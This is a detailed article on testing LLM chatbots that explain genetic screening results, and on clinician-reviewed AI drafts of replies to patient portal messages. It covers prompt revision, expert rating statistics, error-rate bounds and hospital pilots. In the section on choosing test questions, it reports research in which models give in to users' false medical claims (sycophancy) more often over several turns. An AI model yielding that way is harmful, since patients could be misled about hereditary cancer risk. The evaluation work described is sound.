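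A wrong answer about money could affect a patient's health. An uninsured patient who thinks she will have to pay for a counselling appointment might put it off and miss the explanation of which cancer checks she needs. MUSC had already compiled a list of health care resources for uninsured participants who need follow-up care, but the chatbot's answer mentioned only that some hospitals and organisations offer financial help.

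The programme also warns participants about scammers who use genetic testing as a pretext to get insurance details, and promises that its staff will never call to request insurance information or payment. A patient who has just read that she should sort out insurance and payment for her appointment may find a scam call more believable. A clinician who knows Lynch syndrome well could easily miss this danger, but a programme manager would have a good chance of spotting it.

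The correct answer takes fewer than thirty words: "The screening test is free. Your first visit with a genetic counsellor is free too. You or your insurance company will have to pay for care after that."

### Where clinicians took part

Genetic counsellors contributed indirectly through the scripts they use at work. Experts helped supply the questions, but Coen and colleagues do not give the experts' names or professions. After the team finished the prompt, eight people, including two clinician-researchers and a genetic counsellor, rated the model's answers.

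Coen and colleagues give the least detail about the stage in between, when the internal team decided that the answers were accurate enough to stop revising. They do not say who was on this team or whether it included a practising clinician. Of the eight authors listed with their degrees, one is a medical doctor and none is listed with a genetic counselling credential. A counsellor may have helped without becoming an author, and the doctor may have checked every answer, but the article reports neither. It also names no clinician who approved the final prompt or the uploaded documents.

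This was an early feasibility project with no real patients, so the missing sign-off harmed nobody. Coen and colleagues admit that their own bias could affect the revisions. They suggest that other projects could ask genetic counsellors and oncologists to help look for unintended bias and choose good sources. A hospital planning to use a prompt with patients should involve these clinicians before the first draft, because a counsellor brought in only to rate answers cannot change the instruction that caused a poor one.

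### Writing, approving and recording changes

A developer and a counsellor could write the chatbot's prompt together, since the developer knows how the model tends to respond to instructions and the counsellor knows what patients misunderstand. The counsellor would first describe in plain language what a good answer to each type of question should include, and the developer would turn that into instructions. The counsellor should then read the finished prompt as well as the answers, because a bad instruction may not cause a noticeable problem in the answers to 13 test questions.

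Approval works best when reviewers approve only the parts they know well. For the South Carolina chatbot, a genetic counsellor could approve the explanations of inheritance and the referrals, a doctor who treats people with Lynch syndrome could approve the colonoscopy advice, and a programme manager could approve the facts about cost and appointments. Patients could point out wording they find cold or confusing. One named person should still approve the whole prompt, because two instructions can each be sensible and still conflict, as the ban on advice and the screening recommendations did.

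Coen and colleagues call for developers to document every step of prompt engineering, but their own paper shows that this is difficult, because it is inconsistent about whether they used few-shot prompting. This technique puts a few sample questions and good answers into the prompt for the model to imitate. In the abstract, they write that they used it. In the discussion, they list it among other techniques that "could be used" to adjust the responses, and the instructions quoted in the article include no sample answers. The claim appears both in the abstract they submitted in August 2024 and in the one the journal published in June 2025.

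They may have been using the term loosely for the counselling scripts. But another team trying to repeat the work would need to know whether the prompt included sample answers, because these can strongly affect the length, tone and content of what a model writes. If it did, a clinician should have checked them as carefully as text that goes directly to patients.

A useful record would include the exact model and its settings, a dated copy of every source document, and each version of the prompt. For each change, the team should write down the reason, the answers before and after, and who approved it. An entry for the cost problem might read: "Version 7. Added the programme's charges to the prompt because the answer to question 4 told patients that costs vary. Ran all 13 questions again. The programme manager approved the new answer." The team should run all the questions again because a new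 sentence about cost could make the model mention money in an answer about telling a brother about the result.

Coen and colleagues published the final prompt and the question bank, which lets other teams reuse and criticise them. They did not publish the earlier drafts or say how many rounds of revision there were, and the article includes only three answers. None of the three mentions BRCA1, so readers cannot see how the chatbot addressed Anna.

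The team also has to decide when to stop revising, and it would be better to set that standard before starting. For example, the standard could be that no answer contains a factual error and every question needing a clinician leads to a referral. Stopping when everyone is satisfied is risky, because people who have read the same 13 answers many times get used to them.

The team should also ask each question several times, since the model's answer can vary between runs. If a prompt produces a wrong answer to a question in one run out of ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and ten runs will miss it about 35% of the time. Coen and colleagues do not report how many times they ran each question.

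Once the answers meet the standard, the team can test the prompt on the questions it set aside. If this reveals a serious error, the team has to fix the prompt, and those questions then become part of the development set. A fair second test needs new questions, so a team should collect far more than 27 at the start and open them in batches.

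## Expert rating of the answers before patients see them

After finishing the prompt, Coen and colleagues asked eight experts in clinical genomics to rate the chatbot's answers to the 14 evaluation questions. These ratings, along with the three answers printed in the article, are the main published evidence of how well the chatbot performed.

### The South Carolina ratings

The panel consisted of three managers who work with genomic screening programmes, two clinician-researchers, two researchers with PhDs and one genetic counsellor. With only one counsellor, the panel had limited expertise in explaining results to patients, the skill that matters most.

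Each expert received the descriptions of Anna and Josh, the test questions and the chatbot's answers. They independently scored the answers for each patient on eight criteria, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Criterion | What the experts judged | Anna (mean) | Josh (mean) | Both (mean) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Whether the manner suits the news | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 3 |
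| Usability | How easy the chatbot is to use | 4.38 | 4.13 | 4.25 | 3 |
| Boundaries | Whether it avoids unrelated questions | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3 |
| Efficiency | Whether answers are direct, short and complete | 4.00 | 3.75 | 3.88 | 2 |
| Clarity | Whether answers avoid confusion | 3.88 | 3.75 | 3.81 | 2 |
| Robustness | How it copes with vague or incomplete questions | 3.75 | 3.88 | 3.81 | 3 |
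| Domain accuracy | Whether facts about the result and care are right | 3.88 | 3.38 | 3.63 | 1 |
| Programme accuracy | Whether facts about In Our DNA SC are right | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 1 |

The overall mean was 3.86, though the article's discussion gives 3.88, the average of the eight medians. The mean gives tone the same weight as medical accuracy. The two accuracy criteria average 3.44, and the other six average 4.00. Coen and colleagues list domain accuracy among the criteria on which the chatbot "performed well", although it scored lower than six of the eight criteria.

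It is unclear how the experts could judge usability, since they read answers that the team had already collected and the article doesn't mention them using the chatbot. The scores for boundaries and robustness mean little unless the 14 questions included some that were off-topic or vague.

Two of the raters appear only as JS and HS, which match the initials of co-authors Jackilen Shannon and Hadley Smith. If they are the same people, a quarter of the scores came from members of the research team. All eight raters also knew that a language model had written the answers, which could have made them stricter or more lenient. The team could have avoided this problem by mixing in answers written by genetic counsellors and hiding who wrote which. This would also have shown whether 3.63 for medical accuracy is far below what counsellors' written answers would get.

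### What the averages hide

Coen and colleagues don't publish the individual scores, but a reader can work out the accuracy scores from the published means, standard deviations, medians and ranges. If all eight experts gave a whole-number score each time, only one set of scores fits each result:

| Criterion | Scores for Anna's answers | Scores for Josh's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Programme accuracy | 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 |
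| Domain accuracy | 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |

Two experts thought the facts about the programme in Anna's answers were very poor, and two thought they were excellent. They may have understood the scale differently, or some of them may not have known the facts. A programme manager who knows that the first counselling appointment is free would mark down an answer that says costs vary, whereas a researcher at another university might see nothing wrong with it. In that case, the low scores would come from the experts who knew the facts, and averaging them with the high scores would make the answers look better than they were. The article doesn't break the scores down by profession.

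The single rating of 1 for the medical accuracy of Josh's answers is more worrying. That expert may have noticed a dangerous mistake that the other seven missed, or may have been a harsh marker. A hospital would want to know which before letting patients use the chatbot, but the rating form, as the article describes it, collected only scores.

Even if all the experts had agreed, their scores could not show how often the chatbot gives a harmful answer, because each score covers a whole set of answers for one patient. Suppose one chatbot makes a trivial slip in half of its answers, and another gives 13 perfect answers but wrongly tells one patient that her sons cannot inherit the variant. An expert might reasonably give both a 4 for accuracy, even though only the second chatbot's error could lead a family to skip testing.

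### How other evaluations compare

Eight raters is a large panel for this field. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated health answers from language models, and most panels had five members or fewer. Clinicians from a single specialty were the most common raters, and only nine studies mixed clinicians with other people, such as patients or students.

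The gaps in the South Carolina evaluation are also common. Only 12 of the 71 studies rated whether an answer could cause harm, and only eight checked whether the model gave consistent answers when asked the same question again. The limitation researchers named most often was that the ratings were subjective. Some also reported that raters had trouble telling neighbouring scores apart, which is likely when a form doesn't explain how a 3 differs from a 4. Yang and colleagues add that some studies gave raters unsuitable tasks, such as asking clinicians whether patients would find an answer easy to understand.

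There are few better examples in genetics. Of the 172 studies that Changalidis and colleagues reviewed, 122 concerned diagnostics and nine concerned education, and the review's discussion of education focuses on genetics professionals. In *An Underexplored Frontier*, Zhan, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of patient education and communication in rare diseases, most of which are genetic. They found 12, all of which tested a version of ChatGPT. Nine used prepared question sets and eight rated accuracy, but few considered readability or empathy. One of the 12 covered 1,467 questions and answers about rare genetic diseases, many more than the South Carolina evaluation. Its experts found the answers highly accurate overall but still saw errors, so someone would have to check the answers.

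### How many answers a team needs to check

Fourteen questions for two patients make at most 28 answers. Suppose the experts had marked every answer separately and found no serious error in any of them. If the chatbot's true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

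If none of the 28 answers contains a serious error, the bound is about 10%, so as many as one answer in ten could still contain one. To bring the bound below 1%, the team would need 299 answers without a serious error. A single serious error among the 28 would raise the bound to about 16%, and the team would then need 473 answers in total, with no other serious errors, to get below 1%.

Whether a 1% rate of serious errors is low enough depends on how many people use the chatbot. If each of the 1,300 to 1,800 people likely to get a positive result from In Our DNA SC asked five questions, the chatbot would write 6,500 to 9,000 answers. At a 1% rate, 65 to 90 of them would contain serious errors, and at 10%, 650 to 900 would.

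The formula assumes that the answers are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. That is not true here, because the same 14 questions went to the same model with the same prompt and documents. If the chatbot doesn't know about the free appointment when Anna asks, it probably won't know when Josh does. Statisticians correct for this kind of overlap with the formula

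effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of answers per question and ρ, from 0 to 1, measures how closely their errors go together. With two answers per question and a ρ of 0.8, the 28 answers are worth fewer than 16 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to between 17% and 18%.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are a random sample of what patients will ask. The South Carolina question bank was not, and the team tried its questions on only two patient profiles. Neither profile had familial hypercholesterolaemia, which accounts for almost a third of the programme's positive findings, so even a perfect score on the 28 answers would be no evidence about the chatbot's advice on cholesterol. It also assumes that the experts notice every serious error, but reviewers in daily work miss some.

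### Choosing the test questions

A hospital needs two sets of test questions, one to estimate how often ordinary answers go wrong and one to look for dangerous failures.

The first set of questions should resemble real use as closely as possible. There are no chatbot conversations before launch, but genetic counsellors could write down what patients ask after a positive result, in the patients' own words. The team could then draw about 300 of those questions at random, covering each of the three conditions. The questions should be left unedited, because correcting the spelling or adding missing details would make the test easier than the real task.

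The second set should contain adversarial questions. A high failure rate on these wouldn't mean that ordinary patients face the same rate, so the team should report the two sets separately. The team can build the second set by changing one detail at a time. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a study of this kind. Researchers wrote 60 medical cases, presented each to ChatGPT Health under 16 conditions, and compared the 960 responses with the urgency levels that three doctors had assigned independently. A genetics team could pose as a healthy woman of 30, a man who has had colorectal cancer, and a pregnant woman, ask the same question about MLH1 each time, and check whether the answer changes where it should.

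Some of the hard questions should be whole conversations. A patient might tell the chatbot, "My doctor said men can't pass on BRCA1, so my daughters are fine." If the model corrects him, he might reply that his doctor has 30 years of experience. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) describes an experiment on sycophancy, where a model moves towards what the user believes at the expense of medical accuracy. The researchers created 48 kinds of conversation by varying four things, including whether the user claimed medical expertise and whether the user cited evidence for a false claim. Models gave in 2.8 times as often over several turns as in a single exchange. Coen and colleagues don't describe any follow-up questions in their test, so their ratings don't measure this weakness.

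Conversations also show whether the model asks for information it needs. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) had language models and resident physicians question the same simulated patient, with up to 20 turns to reach a diagnosis. The physicians got 48% of 60 difficult cases right, nearly double the models' accuracy, and one model stopped after five turns with only 25% correct. Explaining a known result is easier than making a diagnosis, but a chatbot still sometimes has to ask a question first, such as whether the other parent also carries a variant. The test set should include cases where a question is the only good reply.

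The team should run all of these tests in the finished chatbot. The South Carolina experts rated answers from a developer website, whereas patients would use a hybrid chatbot with scripted sections around the model. The same model can behave differently depending on how people reach it, because the surrounding instructions, tools and safeguards may differ. To measure this difference, *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) put 50 patient questions to two recent GPT versions through ChatGPT, ChatGPT Health or a direct connection for developers. Each question was asked three times in each of five combinations of version and access route, for a total of 750 answers. Repeating the questions makes it possible to separate the effect of the access route from the model's ordinary variation between runs.

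### Marking each answer for errors and harm

Reviewers should rate each answer separately and say what is wrong with it. *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) draws on 142 earlier studies to propose five groups of things to rate, one of which is safety and harm. None of the eight South Carolina criteria directly covers harm. The closest, "boundaries", covers unrelated questions but not dangerous answers to related ones.

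The labels could be as simple as these:

| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No error | Everything is correct, and nothing important is missing | "Each of your children has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the variant." |
| Minor error | The mistake is unlikely to change what the patient does | A misspelt gene name |
| Error that could delay care | The patient might put off an appointment or a test | "The cost of counselling can vary widely", when the first visit is free |
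| Serious error | The patient or a relative could miss needed care or make a decision they cannot undo | "Your sons can't inherit a BRCA1 variant." |
| Serious omission | The answer is true but leaves out something the patient needs to know | An answer about family planning that never says existing relatives may need testing |

Serious omissions should count as serious errors when the team calculates the error rate. They need a separate label because reviewers who check an answer sentence by sentence are likely to overlook them.

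At least two people who did not help write the prompt should mark each answer, without seeing each other's marks. As with approving the prompt, reviewers should mark only what they know well, so the medical content and the programme facts need separate pairs of reviewers. If two reviewers each spend three minutes on an answer, 300 answers take 30 hours in total, which is reasonable for a hospital that plans to use the chatbot for years.

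The team should also report how well the reviewers agreed. Simple percentages can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two counsellors each flag two of 28 answers as dangerous but flag different ones. They agree on 24 answers, or 86%, even though they don't agree on a single dangerous answer. Statisticians usually subtract the agreement expected by chance:

agreement beyond chance = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

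A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Measures differ in how they calculate the agreement expected by chance, and in this example they give very different results. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar measure, is slightly below zero, while Gwet's AC1, designed for cases where one category is rare, is 0.84. The plainest approach is to report how many answers at least one reviewer flagged and how many both flagged. Someone should look at every answer that only one reviewer flagged, because that reviewer may have caught a real danger.

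Finally, the team should choose the pass mark before anyone sees the answers. Coen and colleagues set none, so no score would have counted as a failure. A hospital might require 299 ordinary answers without a serious error, but a good chatbot with a true rate of one serious error per thousand answers would have only a 74% chance of passing. Allowing one serious error in 473 answers gives the same 1% bound and raises that chance to 92%, but requires marking 174 more answers.

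### Patients as raters

Coen and colleagues acknowledge that patients may notice problems that experts don't, and they plan to include patients in later work. Salmi, Lewis and colleagues (2025) show how this might be done in a small study, *A proof-of-concept study for patient use of open notes*. They asked three language models questions about a doctor's note on a visit by a patient with a brain tumour. The doctor who wrote the note and a patient of hers both rated the answers on eight criteria. The form defined each score from 1 to 5, and both raters had a training session. Neither knew which model had written each answer.

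The two raters gave similar scores for accuracy, but the patient tended to score the answers lower for clarity and for empathy and tone. On empathy and tone, their agreement was no better than chance. There were only two raters, both authors of the study, so this could be a difference between two people. It is still a reason for caution about the South Carolina chatbot's score for tone, which was its joint highest, because no one who had received such news rated its answers.

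Patients are less useful than physicians for finding medical errors. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in the style of patients. The physicians' scores differed clearly between the models, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians found more accurate and complete also tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. An evaluation by physicians alone would favour these harder answers. Clear but wrong answers could be approved if only laypeople rated them.

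Asking patients for scores is also less informative than asking what they understood. A woman might rate an answer about inheritance 5 for clarity and still believe that her daughter has a one-in-two chance of cancer. Asking her to explain the answer in her own words would reveal the misunderstanding.

### What people do with good answers

Expert ratings measure the quality of the text, but patients benefit only if they use it well. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the Oxford-led study that AP reported, tested whether people do. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine themselves in everyday medical scenarios, name the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama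 3 or Command R+, or any source they would normally use at home. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full written scenarios, but between 66% and 73% of the time in conversations with participants. These participants included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. People in the comparison group, who mostly used search engines or trusted websites, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. About 43% of all participants chose the right course of action, with no significant difference between the groups.

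Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important details. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Across all the conversations, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which only about a third were relevant. Participants were not much better at picking out the right ones.

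Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The models usually reached the pass mark on medical exam questions about the same conditions, but those scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named relevant conditions 61% of the time, but their results for each scenario showed no relationship to those of real people. Simulated conversations, including the ones in *MedRoundsQA*, can reveal a model's mistakes inexpensively, but they can't show how well patients will do with its help.

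Some of these problems should be smaller for a genetic screening chatbot. Its users don't have to describe symptoms, and the software could supply the gene and medical history automatically. But they still have to pick out the important points from a long answer, remember them and act on them. A patient could easily miss the fact that matters most to her in an answer as long as the one about colonoscopies. The Oxford participants also had nothing at stake, whereas Anna would be in shock and reading about her own risk of cancer.

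All three models are now old, but the researchers were unsure whether newer models' higher scores on medical tests would help real users. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the study with this year's models. The ChatGPT Health study used a newer system but had no human participants. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's registered randomised trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, is complete. It compared a chatbot with ordinary internet searches for laypeople trying to diagnose common diseases. Its results would be a useful check on the Oxford findings, although it also used invented cases.

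The South Carolina team could run a similar test before any patient uses its chatbot. Volunteers who have never had genetic counselling would read Anna's result, use the chatbot for as long as they liked and then close it. The researchers would then ask them whether Anna has cancer, how likely each of her children would be to inherit the variant, and what she should do this month. A comparison group could answer the same questions after reading an ordinary leaflet. If the chatbot left people no better informed than the leaflet, it would add the risk of new errors for little benefit.

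## Clinicians reviewing each draft before it is sent

A language model that passes its tests can still give a patient a wrong answer, so some hospitals have a clinician check every draft before it is sent. They do this for comments on test results and for replies to patients' portal messages.

Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many hospitals use, announced a pilot of drafted replies in April 2023. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology, describes broad rollouts at many US health systems since then. Researchers have mostly studied how often clinicians use the drafts and how long they spend on them, and have seldom checked whether the messages clinicians send are correct.

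### From the patient's message to the reply

Suppose Josh, the invented patient with an MLH1 variant, writes in the portal, "I've already had bowel cancer, so do I still need this appointment?" The record system fills a prompt template with his message and selected facts from his chart, such as his age, medicines, allergies and future appointments, and sends the completed prompt to a language model. The model's draft reply appears next to Josh's message in a clinician's inbox. The clinician can edit and send the draft, or discard it and write a new reply.

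*Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* (Kaur, Budko and colleagues, 2025) includes a template of this kind, written for GPT-3.5. It has slots for the message's category and urgency, and instructions to keep replies preferably under 150 characters, ask follow-up questions if information is missing, and bring the patient in if the problem is very urgent. But it has no slot for the patient's chart, so the prompt would include Josh's cancer only because he mentioned it.

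Better instructions can't make up for missing chart data. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, the model had data on patients' medicines but not the notes from their visits. Even after several rounds of prompt revisions, the researchers found shortcomings in giving information in 40% of 139 drafts and in asking for it in 37%.

A comparison at the Mayo Clinic suggests that drafts improve when the model can search more of the record. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's draft replies to 51 messages from radiotherapy patients with drafts from two systems the hospital runs itself. In the hospital's systems, one model searched the general record and the radiotherapy database for relevant facts, and a second model wrote the reply. Six clinicians, who did not know which system had written each draft,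 judged that about 70% of the in-house drafts needed no editing, compared with about 28% of Epic's. The gap in completeness widened as the messages got harder.

Both the prompts and the access to records differed, so the comparison can't show which of them affected the results. The team was also evaluating its own hospital's systems, and it asked clinicians how much editing a draft would need instead of timing their edits. The clinicians agreed only weakly about which drafts were correct (a kappa of 0.25), so two careful reviewers may correct the same draft differently.

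### Stanford's drafted comments on test results

The closest example to a clinician-reviewed draft explaining a genetic result comes from a tool at Stanford Health Care that drafts result comments, the short explanations that clinicians attach to test results in the portal. *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* (Shah, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot that ran from 13 January to 31 March 2025 and covered laboratory, imaging and pathology results. The hospital chose Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it responded quickly, followed the prompt closely and wrote comments that resembled clinicians' own.

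The hospital invited primary care clinicians in two waves, four weeks apart, and surveyed them after four or eight weeks of use. Of the 244 who tried the tool at least once, 93 answered. Most of them liked it:

- 84.9% found it easy to use.
- 72.0% found it useful for laboratory results, and 63.4% for imaging.
- 71.0% thought it made them more efficient, and 72.0% thought it improved their explanations.
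- 82.8% expected to keep using it, and 41.9% felt motivated to send comments more often.
- 53.8% thought it was ready for wide use.

But 151 users didn't answer the survey, and people who had given up on the tool may have been less likely to respond. The 50 clinicians who called it ready for wide use are only about a fifth of everyone who tried it.

The written comments were less favourable about the content of the drafts. Two researchers split them into 102 phrases and labelled 53 as positive, 38 as negative and 11 as neutral. Of the 25 phrases about the tool's overall usefulness, 20 were positive, but 13 of the 16 about accuracy were negative. One clinician complained of "some labs not addressed or incorrectly addressed". Clinicians can like a tool that makes mistakes, since correcting a draft may still be easier than writing one. Omissions take more work to catch because the clinician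 has to compare the draft with the full list of results to notice a missing abnormal value.

Clinicians' median estimate was that the tool saved 1.1 minutes per result. Individual estimates ranged from 5 minutes saved to 3.3 minutes lost, and nobody timed the work. One clinician had started using the tool less because patients who received its explanations wrote back with more questions. Answering them takes up clinic time, although the patients may have understood more or cared more about their results.

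Shah and colleagues do not report how many drafts clinicians sent unchanged, what they corrected, or how many comments containing errors reached patients. They did not survey patients or follow their care. They recommend measuring inbox time and patients' views, but no follow-up appears to have been published as of October 2026.

The article does not mention genetic reports. Even pathology, where a report can also reveal cancer, received only two comments, both neutral, and one clinician had too little experience to judge it. Inexperience matters for genetics because the check depends on the reviewing clinician's knowledge. A primary care doctor often sees cholesterol results and would probably notice a misread one, but might see an MLH1 result only a few times in a career. A hospital using such a tool for genetic results should send the drafts to a genetic counsellor or another clinician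 who knows the gene.

### Four prompts for fourteen specialties

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, give a more detailed view of what clinicians do with drafts, although the models they studied are now old. They followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties at a Dutch university hospital in Groningen from 1 March to 19 June 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted each incoming message into one of four categories that Epic had chosen: general, results, medications or paperwork. The article also says that patients pick the category themselves, and does not explain how the two fit together. GPT-4 then drafted the reply using a prompt written for that category.

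The hospital prepared these prompts more thoroughly than the South Carolina team prepared its own. Medical and technical experts tested each version on at least 20 old messages per category, and clinicians judged the drafts for correctness, harmfulness and usefulness. Over three to six rounds, the hospital's team fixed errors such as a translation of "hearing loss" as "no ears". Six other physicians then tried the finished prompts for three months in a dummy copy of the record system.

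Sorting messages by category lets a team write more specific instructions, but a message can fit two categories. A woman who asks whether she can stay on the pill after learning she has a BRCA1 variant is asking about both a result and a medicine. A medications prompt written mainly for repeat prescriptions might produce a draft that ignores the variant. The results prompt would have to work for a routine potassium test as well as for BRCA1.

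Clinicians sent 919 replies during the study. They started from the draft in 529 cases (58%) and from a blank page in 390. But in 302 of the 529, the final message matched the draft by less than 10% on a word-matching score, so the clinician had largely rewritten the draft or had opened it by mistake. Only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, matched the draft by 10% or more.

| How the clinician replied | Replies | Median time before starting | Median writing time | Median total time | Median length sent |
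|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 390 | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds | 34 words |
| Draft, less than 10% match | 302 | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds | 37 words |
| Draft, 10% match or more | 227 | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds | 54 words |

Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft spent 14 seconds less writing than those who began with a blank page, but took 19 seconds longer to start, presumably because they had to read the draft as well as the message. Total times, 153 seconds against 157, did not differ statistically significantly. Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft sent longer replies in about the same time, though the study did not measure whether patients wanted them. Clinicians also chose when to use the draft, so the messages in the three rows may have differed in difficulty.

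In the article's one example, a clinician made a useful edit to a draft for a patient who had caught norovirus and needed to send in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting until the virus had cleared, up to three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician changed the wait to four weeks and explained what would happen if the test value was high. Replacing "three" with "four" barely affects a score that counts matching words, but it changes when the patient does the test. The researchers conclude in the abstract that the results imply safe use, but they did not check the drafts or the sent replies for medical errors.

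Use of the drafts varied widely between specialties. Ear, nose and throat doctors started from the draft 93% of the time and oncology clinicians 21%, although everyone had the same four prompts. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest writing prompts for each specialty. They also suspect that telling the model to give no medical advice limited the drafts. The hospital had included that instruction to comply with European rules on medical devices, and the same ban caused trouble in the South Carolina prompt.

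### Use and time in other hospitals

Other hospitals have found similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes 35 studies of drafted replies, most of which used simulated messages or real ones stripped of identifying details. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all those they used, and only sometimes saved time.

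The table compares four American pilots with the Dutch one. The first is an earlier Stanford project, reported in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*. The San Diego figures come from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, and the Colorado figures come from *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024). Some details for all three come from a review of 23 studies, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The fourth pilot, at New York University (NYU), is reported in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025).

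| Hospital | Participants | Drafts used | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 162 clinicians | 20% | No change in reading or writing time |
| UC San Diego | 52 physicians with drafts, 70 without | Not reported | Longer reading, no change in replying |
| University of Colorado | 119 staff | 12% | Staff opinions only |
| NYU Langone | 75 staff | 19.4% | About 7% faster with a draft |
| Groningen | 100 clinicians | 58%, or 25% with at least a 10% match | No significant difference |

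The hospitals counted use in different ways, which may explain part of the gap between Groningen and the others. The Groningen study counted only messages that got a reply, and its clinicians had to complete a training course before getting access.

The strongest evidence that drafts save time comes from NYU. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a ten-month study of more than 55,000 messages, in which the median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without, a saving of 24 seconds. But the system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply, or four for every message that did. A clinician who spent six seconds glancing at each of those four would lose the 24 seconds saved, even if every reply began from its draft. NYU Tandon also acknowledges that the time staff spent reviewing, editing or ignoring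 drafts often cancelled out the gain.

Clinicians may value drafts for reasons other than speed. In the earlier Stanford pilot, their scores for workload and emotional exhaustion improved although their time did not, perhaps because editing is less tiring than writing from scratch. Enthusiasm for a new tool may also have contributed, since the pilot compared the same clinicians before and after they began using it. San Diego's physicians liked the drafts as a compassionate starting point. However, patients may find the drafts harder to read. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), 16 primary care physicians rated drafts as more empathetic than staff replies, but a text analysis showed that the drafts were longer and more complex.

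### How much clinicians would have to change

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, a Dartmouth-led team (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) tried to estimate editing work without showing clinicians the drafts. They collected over 146,000 pairs of patient messages and clinicians' replies from one hospital system. They trained models on about 144,000 pairs and drew test sets of 100 to 300 messages from the rest.

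For each test message, a language model compared a draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently. It counted the content that matched (M), the content a clinician would have to add (A) and the content a clinician would have to delete (D). The score combines them:

score = 2M / (2M + A + D)

Suppose a draft has eight sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two sentences appear in both. The clinician would have to delete six sentences and add three, which is nine edits instead of the 13 needed if nothing matched. The draft saves four of the 13 edits, so its score is 4/13, or about 0.31. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as the share of editing work that the draft saves. Their best models scored 0.25 and 0.26, which would mean about a quarter less editing.

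The score was also low, at 0.24, when the team used one clinician's reply as the draft for another. Two competent clinicians evidently write quite different replies to the same message, so a low score doesn't mean that a draft is bad. The score probably also overstates how much clinicians would edit, because they may keep sentences in an acceptable draft that they would never have written themselves. On the other hand, it leaves out reading time and treats deleting a sentence as the same amount of work as writing one.

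The comparison also found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small models without extra guidance did so in only 2% of their drafts. The models proposed a treatment plan in 82% of drafts, compared with 19% of replies for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who complained of constant nausea. The draft was about adjusting her diet, but the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

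The announcement describes a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies, and warns that physicians may take longer to edit a draft than to write a reply. The paper says that the hospital does not use these models for live messages, and the team has not yet measured editing time. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told Dartmouth that editing might need to fall below 30% before the drafts bring a substantial benefit. He thinks that at 75%, writing from scratch may be quicker. The team estimates that its best models would leave clinicians with about three-quarters of the editing.

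### What the time is worth in genetic screening

These studies give little reason to expect drafts to save much time if clinicians review them properly. Clinicians' estimates are more favourable than the measurements, and the largest measured saving is under half a minute per reply. Clinicians could save more time by reading less carefully, but that would defeat the purpose of the review. According to Hu and colleagues' summary of Chen and colleagues' test with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of unedited drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

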